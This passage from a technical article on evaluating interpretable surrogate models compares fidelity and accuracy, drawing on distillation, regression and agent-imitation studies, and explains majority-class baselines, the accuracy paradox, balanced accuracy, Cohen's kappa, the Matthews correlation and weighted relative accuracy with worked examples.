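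Experiments in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* fit this pattern. The researchers trained student networks to classify small photographs into 100 classes, with varying numbers of artificial images added to the training data. When teacher and student were single networks of the same design, a student trained with few artificial images was more accurate than its teacher, and adding more raised its fidelity but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate combination of three networks, adding more images raised fidelity and slightly raised accuracy.

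The same paper gives an example of a student that copies its teacher's mistakes. The researchers trained a teacher on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which gave it an accuracy of about 85%. When trained on enough images labelled by this teacher, a student with the same architecture agreed with it on over 99% of test images but was no more accurate.

Results differ on how fidelity relates to the student's performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the student's improvement on small data sets, even when teacher and student have the same design. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

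Imperfect copying can even be an advantage. Accidents in the training data give an overfitted black box small irregularities in the boundary between its classes. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) train copies to learn how far each artificial case is from the nearest point where the black box's prediction changes, rather than only the case's predicted class. Small irregularities have little effect on these distances, so the copies tend to leave them out.

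Jiménez and Pujol tested the method on six data sets, with neural networks and boosted trees as the copies. The table compares these copies with ordinary ones trained on the black box's labels. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Copy | Errors, standard smoothing | Disagreements, standard smoothing | Errors, best smoothing | Disagreements, best smoothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small network | −7.5% | +3.8% | −12.4% | −4.2% |
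| Medium network | −7.0% | +7.7% | −15.1% | −1.6% |
| Large network | −16.6% | +6.0% | −19.9% | −4.1% |
| Boosted trees | +0.9% | +59.8% | −5.2% | +14.2% |

With standard smoothing, the networks became more accurate and less faithful, as Zhou's argument would suggest. With the best amount of smoothing for each case, they improved on both measures, but the boosted trees still gained accuracy and lost fidelity. The figures for the best smoothing are probably optimistic, since they reflect whichever setting scored best. None of these copies is a readable model, and Jiménez and Pujol measured fidelity on artificial cases spread evenly over the feature space but accuracy on real ones, so the formula linking the two scores doesn't apply.

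### Eshbaugh's experiments

Eshbaugh studied the same problem for models that predict numbers. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, a linear surrogate on the network's predictions, and a second linear model on the true values. Eshbaugh measured fidelity by $R^2$ against the network's predictions and accuracy by $R^2$ against the true values.

| Data | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's accuracy | Directly trained linear model's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
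|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The artificial data follow the curve $y = x \sin x$ with random noise. No straight line fits this curve, so both linear models fail. On the insurance data, the surrogate matches the network closely but predicts the true costs less well than the linear model built without the network.

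The surrogate's accuracy is 0.20 below the network's, although its fidelity is only 0.08 below a perfect score. This is possible because the earlier limit on the gap doesn't apply to $R^2$, which uses squared errors. The network's typical error is $\sqrt{0.13} = 0.36$ standard deviations of the true costs. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the true costs, the surrogate's typical distance from the network is $\sqrt{0.08} = 0.28$ standard deviations. In the worst case these add up to 0.64, which would give the surrogate an $R^2$ of $1 - 0.64^2 = 0.59$.

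Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, finds the linear formula that best fits the true values in the training data, so no linear surrogate can beat it on those cases. The usual decision tree algorithms, however, choose one split at a time and may miss the best tree, so a surrogate tree fitted to a black box's predictions could be more accurate than a tree fitted to the true values. The insurance result is therefore weak evidence about surrogate trees.

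The insurance gap of 0.11 is still surprisingly large. If all the models were scored on the cases used to fit them, the surrogate's $R^2$ could fall below the directly trained model's by at most 0.13, the share of the variance that the network fails to explain. It would fall that far only if the network's errors were a linear function of the features, which is the kind of error a network should easily learn to correct. The result may therefore depend heavily on this particular network or on how the data were split.

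Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage over the linear model to nonlinear patterns, which a linear surrogate can't represent. Data on the strength of concrete are consistent with this: the surrogate missed about 36% of the variance in the network's predictions, and this part seems to have contained nearly all of the network's advantage over a directly trained linear model.

In the California housing experiment, both models learned only from the middle 80% of districts by income, so the experiment also tests whether fidelity indicates accuracy when the population changes. Eshbaugh's 2026 poster gives both models' root mean squared errors against the true prices.

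| Districts | Surrogate's fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest-income 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest-income 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's error is 38% larger than the network's in the middle group but 9% smaller in the highest-income group, although its fidelity is similar in both. In the lowest-income group, where fidelity is lowest, the surrogate's accuracy is closer to the network's than in the middle group. The surrogate's advantage in the highest-income group is the least certain of these results, because the gap between the models is only 0.086 and Eshbaugh gives the network's error as 0.927 ± 0.069. The surrogate may do better there because the network's nonlinear patterns extrapolate badly to incomes outside its training range.

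### Agents that act in an environment

Bewley extends Zhou's argument to agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as a program that drives a simulated car. There is usually no single correct action to serve as a true label. Researchers instead give the agent rewards, for example for making progress without crashing, and use its expected total reward in place of accuracy.

Fidelity is also ambiguous for agents, because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next. A researcher can measure agreement in the situations the black box encounters, in those the surrogate encounters when it is in control, or in a few that seem important. The results can differ a lot, since one different action may lead the surrogate into a situation the black box would never have reached.

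For agents that act over many steps, high fidelity doesn't guarantee similar performance. Suppose a surrogate copies 99.9% of the black box's actions and its deviations occur at random. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of deviating at least once, and one deviation might cause a crash. Two agents can also earn the same reward in very different ways, so similar performance doesn't guarantee high fidelity.

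*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) illustrates the problem with decision trees trained to imitate two hand-written controllers in a traffic simulator. At each step, the controller chose one of five acceleration levels for each of the eleven vehicles on a shared track. One controller was itself a decision tree with 39 leaves, so a surrogate tree could in principle copy it exactly. The other included a feedback mechanism that no finite tree could fully reproduce.

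The researchers grew a large tree for each controller and pruned it to get a series of smaller ones. They measured how often each tree's acceleration matched the controller's. Then they used the trees to drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps and recorded failures, which were either collisions or traffic coming to a standstill.

Even the smallest trees chose the controller's action more than 90% of the time on average. Trees with higher fidelity generally failed less often, but medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones. According to Bewley's later paper, the medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes, although the largest trees matched more than 99.9% of actions in unseen test data. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a tree with fewer leaves may change its acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly, but they didn't test this. Failures were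 rare except at the heaviest pruning, averaging one or two for trees that imitated the first controller and three or four for those that imitated the second, so a twofold difference could easily be chance.

Bewley's second example is a 2019 study by Coppens and colleagues of an agent that plays a Mario game. They trained a tree for fidelity and then measured its reward. As the tree grew, its reward levelled off about 30% below the black box's. Increasing the depth from six to seven doubled the tree's size without improving its reward.

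Bewley agrees with Zhou that researchers should choose one purpose. Researchers who want to replace the black box can let the surrogate act, see where it performs badly, and query the black box there. The surrogate may then be a less exact copy, which doesn't matter if it earns a high reward. Researchers who want to explain the black box should normally measure fidelity in the situations that the black box itself encounters, and have no reason to put the surrogate in control. Bewley criticises a 2018 study for mixing the two approaches. The study trained a tree on situations it encountered while in control, then analysed the tree to prove that the black box was stable, even though the black box might encounter very different situations.

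## The majority-class baseline

A rule that gives every case the same class is correct as often as that class occurs. In the running example, always predicting "negative" gives an accuracy of 90%, so a model that scores 90% may have learned nothing. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same rule would score only 50%, and 90% would be a good result.

### The accuracy paradox

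When one class is rare, a useful model can be less accurate than a constant rule. This is called the accuracy paradox, and it arose in weather forecasting long before machine learning. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a trial in the spring of 1884 in which J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States.

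| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | All forecasts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast no tornado** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **All forecasts** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley's forecasts gave warning of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have missed them all. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, although most people living in those districts would have considered a missed tornado worse.

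Accuracy remained popular regardless. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) reviewed the papers from the 1999–2003 meetings of a leading machine-learning conference. Each year, between 58% and 80% of the papers that compared classifiers reported only accuracy.

### The constant's fidelity

Fidelity has the same problem, because a rule that always predicts the same class agrees with the black box exactly as often as the black box predicts that class. In the example, always predicting "negative" gives a fidelity of 92.0%, compared with 94.8% for the surrogate.

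The constant's fidelity is higher here than its accuracy because the black box predicts the rare class less often than it occurs. Classifiers often do this. If 100 patients each have a 30% risk of dying, about 30 of them will die, but a classifier with the usual threshold of 50% will predict death for none of them, even if it estimates every risk correctly.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the class frequencies needed to calculate the scores of a constant prediction on four data sets. They mainly study whether surrogates are less faithful for some groups of people than for others. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each data set as black boxes. One data set covers 21,139 hospital patients, and the task is to predict death in intensive care.

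| Task | Black box | Black box's accuracy | Constant's accuracy | Constant's fidelity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 89.4% | 88% | 96% |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 88.1% | 88% | 92% |
| Income above $50,000 | Logistic regression | 85.3% | 78% | 81% |
| Income above $50,000 | Neural network | 85.8% | 78% | 80% |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 68.5% | 55% | 65% |
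| Reoffending | Neural network | 67.5% | 55% | 62% |
| Passing the bar exam | Logistic regression | 78.5% | 95% | 75% |
| Passing the bar exam | Neural network | 88.8% | 95% | 88% |

In the hospital data, 88% of patients belong to the majority class, survivors, but the logistic regression predicts that class 96% of the time. A surrogate that predicted survival for every patient would therefore have a fidelity of 96%. That is higher than the fidelity of all four TREPAN trees, though only slightly higher for one of them. Yet a doctor could not use this surrogate to learn which patients the model classifies as at risk.

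The pattern is reversed in the bar exam data because of how Balagopalan and colleagues trained the models. Since 95% of the students passed, even well-tuned black boxes predicted failure for fewer than 1% of them, so a constant prediction of passing would have had a fidelity above 99%. The researchers then repeated the cases of students who failed until the two classes were equally common in the training data. The retrained models predicted failure much more often, which lowered the constant's fidelity to 75% and 88% and left both models less accurate than the constant.

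In another experiment on the same data, Balagopalan and colleagues kept only the features that carried no information about a student's race. Every model then predicted a single class for all students. A white-box model that always predicts that class matches such a black box perfectly, and they call the resulting explanations trivial.

### Subtracting the baseline

The simplest correction is to subtract the constant's score from the model's. In the running example, this gives an accuracy gain of 2.4 percentage points for the surrogate (92.4 − 90.0) and 4.0 points for the black box (94.0 − 90.0). The surrogate's fidelity gain is 2.8 points (94.8 − 92.0).

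Arzamasov and colleagues report this difference as a "relative accuracy increase", or a "relative fidelity increase" for fidelity. The names are misleading because a relative increase is normally the difference divided by the baseline, and they don't divide by anything. From 90.0% to 92.4%, the relative increase is 2.4/90.0, or 2.7%, which is close to the difference of 2.4 points. But with a baseline of 50%, a gain of 10 points would be a relative increase of 20%.

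With two classes, it's easy to see where a gain comes from. A model that predicts "negative" for a case gives the same answer as the constant, so only its positive predictions can make a difference. Each correct one gains a case and each wrong one loses a case:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{correct positive predictions} - \text{wrong positive predictions}}{n}$$

Of the surrogate's 60 positive predictions, 42 are correct and 18 are wrong, a net gain of 24 cases in 1,000. For fidelity, 44 match the black box's predictions and 16 do not, a net gain of 28.

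A model therefore beats the constant only if more than half of its positive predictions are right. Of Finley's positive predictions, 28 were right and 72 were wrong, and his forecasts have a gain of −1.6 points. Subtracting the constant's accuracy gives the constant a score of zero, but it doesn't remove the accuracy paradox.

Of the hospital models, the logistic regression gains about 1.4 points and the neural network about 0.1. The network's gain is too small to distinguish from zero because the 88% is a rounded figure. Combined with how often each model predicts death, these gains suggest that the logistic regression identified roughly 22% of the deaths and the network roughly 34%. The network found more of the dying patients despite gaining almost nothing in accuracy, but it also raised more false alarms.

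*DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for building surrogates from single-split trees, uses accuracy-type fidelity but notes that such measures may be inadequate when classes are imbalanced or some mistakes are more serious than others. One remedy in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues is to calculate fidelity separately for each class, which is also the first step in calculating the balanced measures in the next section.

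### Comparing gains across data sets

Subtracting the baseline gives all data sets the same zero point but not the same scale, because the largest possible gain is the share of cases outside the majority class. Arzamasov and colleagues used a bankruptcy data set with 2% positives, so no model can gain more than 2 points on it. Their "ring" data set has two classes of equal size, so a model can gain up to 50 points.

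Suppose a model removes half of the majority-class baseline's errors on both data sets. Its accuracy gain is 1 point on the bankruptcy data and 25 on ring, an average of 13. Perfect predictions on the bankruptcy data would raise the average to only 13.5, and so would one more point on ring.

The class frequencies that Arzamasov and colleagues list for all 30 data sets show that the largest possible gain varies widely. It averages about 30 points. The 12 data sets in which the smaller class makes up more than 40% of cases account for 60% of the total possible gain, while the five in which it makes up 10% or less account for only 4%. Balanced data sets can therefore dominate an average, but they may not, because the actual gain will be small if the features contain little information about the class.

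Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Percentage points work well for counting correct predictions, since one point is always 10 cases in 1,000. They are less suited to judging how well a method learns across many kinds of problem. Demšar quotes the researcher Geoffrey Webb's doubt that error rates from different domains are comparable at all, and adds that averages are easier to defend when the problems are related, such as data on one disease from several hospitals.

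Subtracting the baseline score also does not change the difference between two models tested on the same cases, because the score cancels out. The surrogate leads the directly trained white box by one point with or without the correction.

### Dividing by the room left

To put data sets on a common scale, a researcher can divide the gain by the room left above the baseline:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

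The surrogate's fidelity is 2.8 points above the constant's, out of a possible 8.0, or 35%. The constant disagrees with the black box on 80 cases and the surrogate on 52, which is 35% fewer. The same calculation for accuracy gives 24% for the surrogate and 40% for the black box. A perfect model scores 100% on this measure for every data set.

The $R^2$ used for numerical predictions has the same form, with a constant equal to the black box's average score as its baseline.

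Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, uses the same ratio with a different baseline. It replaces the constant's score with the agreement expected by chance if the two models made their predictions independently but kept their overall class frequencies. The black box predicts "positive" for 8% of cases and the surrogate for 6%, so the expected agreement is

$$0.08 \times 0.06 + 0.92 \times 0.94 = 0.870$$

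and kappa is $(0.948 - 0.870)/(1 - 0.870) = 0.60$. The surrogate looks better on this scale than on the previous one, at 60% against 35%, because random guessing with these frequencies is easier to beat than the best constant.

The choice of baseline changes the sign of the score for Finley's tornado forecasts, which is −86% against the constant and 36% against chance. The second figure comes from *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by the Australian weather research organisation CAWCR, which calls kappa by its meteorological name, the Heidke skill score. A constant forecast always has a kappa of zero, so any positive association between forecasts and tornadoes gives a kappa above zero, even if it is too weak to improve on the constant's accuracy.

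Two recent papers use kappa because raw agreement can be misleading. One of them, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares two automatic classifiers that label a language model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. The classifiers agreed on 82.3% of one group of 3,232 cases, but kappa was only 0.35. On another group, agreement was slightly lower, at 80.8%, but kappa was higher, at 0.42.

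*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large models for tabular data. Its conditions for a faithful surrogate include an accuracy within three points of the model's and a kappa of at least 0.8, both averaged over 49 data sets. The surrogate in the running example would meet the first condition, with a difference of 1.6 points, but not the second. On the hospital data, a constant prediction would also meet the first condition, since its accuracy is 1.4 points below that of the logistic regression, but it would fail the second because its kappa is zero.

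#### When the ratio is unstable

Dividing by the room left for improvement gives an unreliable ratio when that room is small, because each test case changes the ratio by one divided by the number of cases on which the constant disagrees with the black box. In the example, they disagree on 80 cases, so each case changes the ratio by 1.25 percentage points. Sampling error alone gives the surrogate's 35% a margin of about 15 points either way.

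If a black box predicts "positive" for only 5 cases in 1,000, a surrogate that disagrees with it on 3 cases has a fidelity of 99.7% but a ratio of 40%. One that disagrees on 8 has a fidelity of 99.2% but a ratio of −60%. The ratio can't exceed 100%, but here it could fall as low as −19,900%. One data set like this could outweigh dozens of others in an average. Demšar warns about this sensitivity to outliers.

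If the black box predicts only one class, as in the bar exam experiment, there is no room for improvement over the baseline and the ratio is undefined. *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023) had a similar problem with its scale for methods that combine several models, which gives −1 to the best single model and 0 to the best method tested. When no method beat the single model, the formula required division by zero, so the researchers assigned −10 to every method that did worse. Any average over data sets then depends partly on that arbitrary penalty.

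That scale divides by the lead of the best method tested, while the earlier formula divides by the distance to a perfect score. Using the lead makes sense when the score is accuracy, because patients with identical features can have different outcomes, so 100% accuracy may be impossible. *An Open Source AutoML Benchmark* (2019), which compares systems that choose and tune models automatically, sets a constant predictor at 0 and a tuned random forest at 1. If the black box replaced the forest, the surrogate in the running example would score 2.4/4.0, or 60%.

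This ratio becomes unstable when the stronger model barely beats the constant. On the hospital data, the neural network's gain is about 0.1 points, so a surrogate with a gain of one point would score about 1,000%. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting the gain in percentage points together with the baseline, which still lets readers calculate a ratio.

### Which constant to use

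For accuracy, the constant prediction can come from the training data or the test data. The "most frequent" option in *DummyClassifier*, from the Python library scikit-learn, predicts the most common label in the training set. Arzamasov and colleagues do the same. By contrast, the "no-information rate" in *Evaluating Test Sets*, for the R package caret, is the share of the largest class in the test set.

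Someone could have used the training majority as a prediction rule, because it was known before the test. Choosing the test majority requires hindsight, but it gives the highest score any constant prediction could achieve. The two are usually the same class, but they can differ when the classes are almost equal and the training set is small. One data set in the study by Arzamasov and colleagues has 51% positives, and a random training sample of 100 cases from it would contain more negatives than positives over a third of the time. The constant prediction would then score 49% instead of 51%, which would add two percentage points to every model's gain.

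The difference can be much larger if the population changes between training and test. If 30% of the training cases and 60% of the test cases are positive, always predicting the training majority class (negative) gives 40% accuracy on the test set, while always predicting the test majority class (positive) gives 60%. A model with 55% accuracy would beat the training-majority baseline by 15 points and fall five points short of the test-majority baseline.

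caret also tests whether a model's accuracy exceeds the no-information rate by more than chance would explain. For the surrogate in the running example, a predictor with a true accuracy of 90% would get at least 924 of 1,000 cases right only about once in 200 tests. The gain of 2.4 points is therefore probably real, even though it is small.

For fidelity, the constant should be the black box's own most frequent prediction. Using the frequency of the true labels instead can cause large errors in either direction. With the hospital's logistic regression, subtracting 88% would give a constant a fidelity gain of eight points, when its true gain is zero. The logistic regression for the bar exam predicts a pass for only 75% of students, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 90% is 15 points above the baseline. Subtracting the 95% pass rate would put it five points below.

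The constant's fidelity must also be measured on the same cases as the surrogate's. If a generator spreads artificial cases evenly over the feature space, the black box may label a much larger share of them positive than it does of real patients. If the black box in the running example labelled 40% of the artificial cases positive, the constant would agree with it on only 60% of them, and a fidelity of 94.8% would be a gain of almost 35 points instead of 2.8.

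## Balanced accuracy and balanced fidelity

Subtracting the constant's score moves the zero point, but the common class still supplies most of the score. A more direct remedy is to calculate the share of correct predictions separately for each true class and then average the shares. The 100 positives in the running example then count as much as the 900 negatives. The result is balanced accuracy. With two classes,

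$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate}}{2}$$

The surrogate correctly identifies 42 of the 100 positives and 882 of the 900 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is (42.0% + 98.0%)/2 = 70.0%. The black box correctly identifies 60 positives and 880 negatives, which gives 78.9%. It leads the surrogate by 8.9 points in balanced accuracy, compared with 1.6 points in raw accuracy.

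A constant predictor correctly classifies every case in one class and none in the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, however rare the positives are. Random guessing also averages 50%. For example, a rule that labels a random 30% of cases positive will correctly classify about 30% of the positives and 70% of the negatives.

This fixed baseline removes the accuracy paradox from Finley's tornado forecasts. He correctly predicted 54.9% of the tornadoes and 97.4% of the cases without one, for a balanced accuracy of 76.1%. Balanced accuracy also reverses the order of the two hospital models in the previous section, with the neural network at roughly 65% and the logistic regression at 60%.

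Arzamasov and colleagues subtract the constant model's score from balanced accuracy, as they do from raw accuracy. The constant model's balanced accuracy is always 50%, so the largest possible gain is 50 points on every data set. Gains on their bankruptcy data, with 2% positives, and their evenly split "ring" data can therefore be compared on the same scale.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) introduces balanced accuracy as the accuracy a model would have on a balanced data set. If you copied the positives in the example until there were 900, the same as the number of negatives, the surrogate would be right on 378 positives and 882 negatives, or 70.0% of 1,800 cases.

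A reader can't recover balanced accuracy from raw accuracy. The directly trained white box is correct on 914 cases. Its balanced accuracy is 57.0% if those are 14 positives and all 900 negatives, but 95.2% if they are all 100 positives and 814 negatives.

### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the average runs over all of them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct predictions in class } k}{\text{cases in class } k}$$

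A model that always predicts the same class is right about one of the $K$ classes, so it scores $1/K$, or 33.3% with three classes. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) notes that an unskilled classifier gets this score regardless of class imbalance.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, construct a test set with classes of 800, 150 and 50 cases. Their classifier's balanced accuracy is 69.4%, below its accuracy of 89.0%, because it does worse on the smaller classes. Each case in the class of 50 changes balanced accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point, 16 times as much as a case in the class of 800. A few wrong labels in a rare class can therefore distort the result. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *Balanced Accuracy* but still recommend the measure.

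### Averaging over the black box's classes

Balanced fidelity is the same average taken over the 80 cases that the black box calls positive and the 920 that it calls negative:

$$\text{balanced fidelity} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{44}{80} + \frac{904}{920}\right) = \frac{55.0\% + 98.3\%}{2} = 76.6\%$$

Although raw fidelity is 94.8%, the surrogate reproduces only 55.0% of the black box's positive predictions, missing 36 of 80. Doctors who wanted to use it to understand why the black box flags certain patients would therefore have a surrogate that misses nearly half of them. The black box correctly flagged 24 of these 36 patients.

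*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) measures fidelity separately for each class, without averaging the results. The method finds combinations of feature values strongly associated with each class the black box predicts, and selects a short list of them to explain that class. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases the black box assigns to that class that the explanation model also assigns to it. The data include questions sorted into 50 types, where an explanation of one rare type could fail completely with little effect on overall fidelity.

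Fidelity for a single class can be misleading on its own. A surrogate that put every case in one class would have a fidelity of 100% for that class and zero for all the others. Averaging fidelity over the classes, or reporting it for each class, reveals this problem.

Researchers also have to state how they grouped the cases. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation metrics lists true labels as an alternative reference for per-class fidelity. If the cases are grouped by true class, the surrogate in the example agrees with the black box on 70 of the 100 sick patients and 878 of the 900 healthy ones, an average of 83.8%. This average is a reasonable measure of how well the surrogate imitates the black box on sick and on healthy patients. It is less informative about the black box's positive predictions, because the black box classifies 40 of the 100 sick patients as negative.

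Balanced fidelity is undefined if the black box predicts only one class, as in the bar exam experiment. A researcher can then report only that the black box predicted the same class for every example in the test set.

### Other measures of agreement

The same four counts (44, 36, 16 and 904) give several other measures. The table shows each one for the surrogate, then with the class names swapped, and then with the surrogate instead of the black box as the reference. The last column is for a rule that always predicts "negative".

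| Measure | Surrogate | Classes exchanged | Models exchanged | Always "negative" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw fidelity | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Balanced fidelity | 76.6% | 76.6% | 84.8% | 50.0% |
| Youden's index | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0 |
| F1 score | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | undefined |

**Youden's index** is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. It equals twice the balanced score minus 1, so the two always rank models in the same order. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) dates the index to 1884. Youden reintroduced it in 1950. Brodersen and colleagues set out the advantages of balanced accuracy over raw accuracy in 2010.

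Collot and colleagues give the index a practical meaning. Suppose a hospital uses the surrogate to estimate how many patients the black box would flag. If the black box flags a share $x$ of patients, the surrogate will flag

$$0.550x + 0.017(1-x)$$

of them, and the slope of this line is Youden's index, 0.533. If the black box flags 8% of patients at one hospital and 18% at another, the surrogate will flag 6.0% and 11.3%. It shrinks a difference of 10 points to 5.3, provided that its agreement with the black box within each class is the same at both hospitals.

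**The F1 score** leaves out the cases that both models call negative, so it depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Swapping the classes in the example raises it from 0.63 to 0.97. Baygin and colleagues increase the number of correctly identified negatives from 0 to 10,000 and hold the other three counts fixed. F1 stays at 0.90, while the Matthews correlation rises from −0.10 to 0.90.

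Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts it with balanced accuracy on this point, but the difference is smaller than it sounds, because balanced accuracy also gives every form of random guessing the same expected score.

**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' labels, with positive coded as 1 and negative as 0:

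$$\frac{44 \times 904 - 36 \times 16}{\sqrt{80 \times 920 \times 60 \times 940}} = 0.61$$

It runs from −1 to 1. For a constant predictor, the formula divides by zero, and Baygin and colleagues note that scikit-learn reports 0 in that case.

Chicco and colleagues show that the Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of two versions of Youden's index, one for each choice of reference. In the table, the index is 0.53 with the black box as the reference, because the surrogate reproduces only 55% of the black box's positive predictions. It rises to 0.70 with the surrogate as the reference, because 73% of the surrogate's positive predictions (44 of 60) match the black box's. Balanced fidelity uses only the 55% and the corresponding percentage for negative predictions, while the Matthews correlation uses both indices.

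### Balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation?

Researchers disagree about which of these measures is best when one class is rare. Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that the Matthews correlation is more reliable than F1 or accuracy because it is high only if a classifier does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) also describes it as the more balanced summary.

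Chicco and colleagues extend the argument to balanced accuracy with an extreme example. A test set has 100,000 positives and 10 negatives, and a classifier correctly classifies 90,000 of the positives and 9 of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but only 9 of its 10,009 negative predictions are correct, and its Matthews correlation is 0.03. They call the balanced accuracy misleading here because a negative prediction is almost always wrong.

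The best reply comes from another example in their own paper, which shows that a useful test for a rare disease can have a low Matthews correlation. The test detects 99% of the patients with the disease and clears 95% of those without it, but only one person in 1,000 has the disease. The Matthews correlation is 0.14, since only 2% of the positive results are correct. Chicco and colleagues nevertheless consider the classifier well informed, because a positive result makes the disease 19 times as likely and a negative result almost rules it out.

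The main advantage of balanced accuracy is that it does not change with the class mix as long as the classifier's accuracy on each class stays the same. Baygin and colleagues take a classifier that correctly labels 80% of positives and 90% of negatives, and reduce the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. Balanced accuracy stays at 85%, while F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.02, the Matthews correlation from 0.70 to 0.07 and kappa from 0.70 to 0.01. Chicco and colleagues agree and advise against comparing Matthews correlations from data sets with different class mixes. This matters for studies that average results over many data sets. In practice, though, accuracy on each class often changes along with the class mix, for example because one hospital sees more severe cases than another, and no formula corrects for that.

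The choice of metric can change which model ranks highest. Chicco and colleagues trained four classifiers to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 people. Naïve Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, had the highest balanced accuracy (72.2%) but the lowest Matthews correlation (0.41). A decision tree had the highest Matthews correlation (0.45). Each test set held only about 12 people and the researchers averaged only 10 runs, so the results don't establish which classifier is better.

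Collot and colleagues report a similar reversal in a larger sample. They wanted to choose between two automatic "judges" that check a language model's responses for safety violations. The test set had 1,000 responses, including 83 violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations found | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.42 |
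| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge because they want to compare violation rates between language models, and a judge with a higher Youden's index preserves more of the difference between those rates. Their argument is sound for that purpose. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy led to the judge that ranked the language models best in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew each judge's true positive and false positive rates at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage of balanced accuracy might be larger or smaller among judges that anyone would seriously consider.

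The choice of measure for a surrogate depends on how people will read it. Balanced fidelity suits someone who starts from the black box's predictions and wants to know how many of each kind the surrogate reproduces. Others start from the surrogate's rules and take "predict positive" to mean that the black box would also predict positive. They need to know that this holds for 73% of such cases. The Matthews correlation combines both concerns but doesn't show which one lowered the score. Printing the four counts takes little space and lets readers calculate any of these measures. Baygin and colleagues include the counts in their reporting checklist.

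### Weighted relative accuracy

Some methods look for one good rule instead of a complete classifier. An example is "if the patient is over 65 and has high blood pressure, the risk is high", with no prediction for anyone else. This is called subgroup discovery, and a common score for such a rule is weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc). Arzamasov and colleagues define it as

$$\text{WRAcc} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\frac{n^+}{n} - \frac{N^+}{N}\right)$$

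where the rule covers $n$ of the $N$ cases, $n^+$ of the covered cases are positive, and $N^+$ cases are positive overall. The bracket shows how much more common positives are under the rule than in the whole data set, and the factor in front favours rules that cover many cases.

This is balanced accuracy on another scale. We can treat the rule as a classifier that predicts "positive" for the cases it covers and "negative" for the rest. Let $p = N^+/N$ be the share of positives, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the true negative rate.

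1. The covered positives make up a share $n^+/N = pt$ of all cases.
2. The covered cases make up a share $n/N = pt + (1-p)f$.
3. Multiplying out the definition gives $\text{WRAcc} = n^+/N - p \times n/N = pt - p\,[\,pt + (1-p)f\,]$.
4. Collecting terms gives $p(1-p)(t-f)$.
5. Since $t - f$ is Youden's index, which equals $2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$,

$$\text{WRAcc} = p(1-p)\,(2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1)$$

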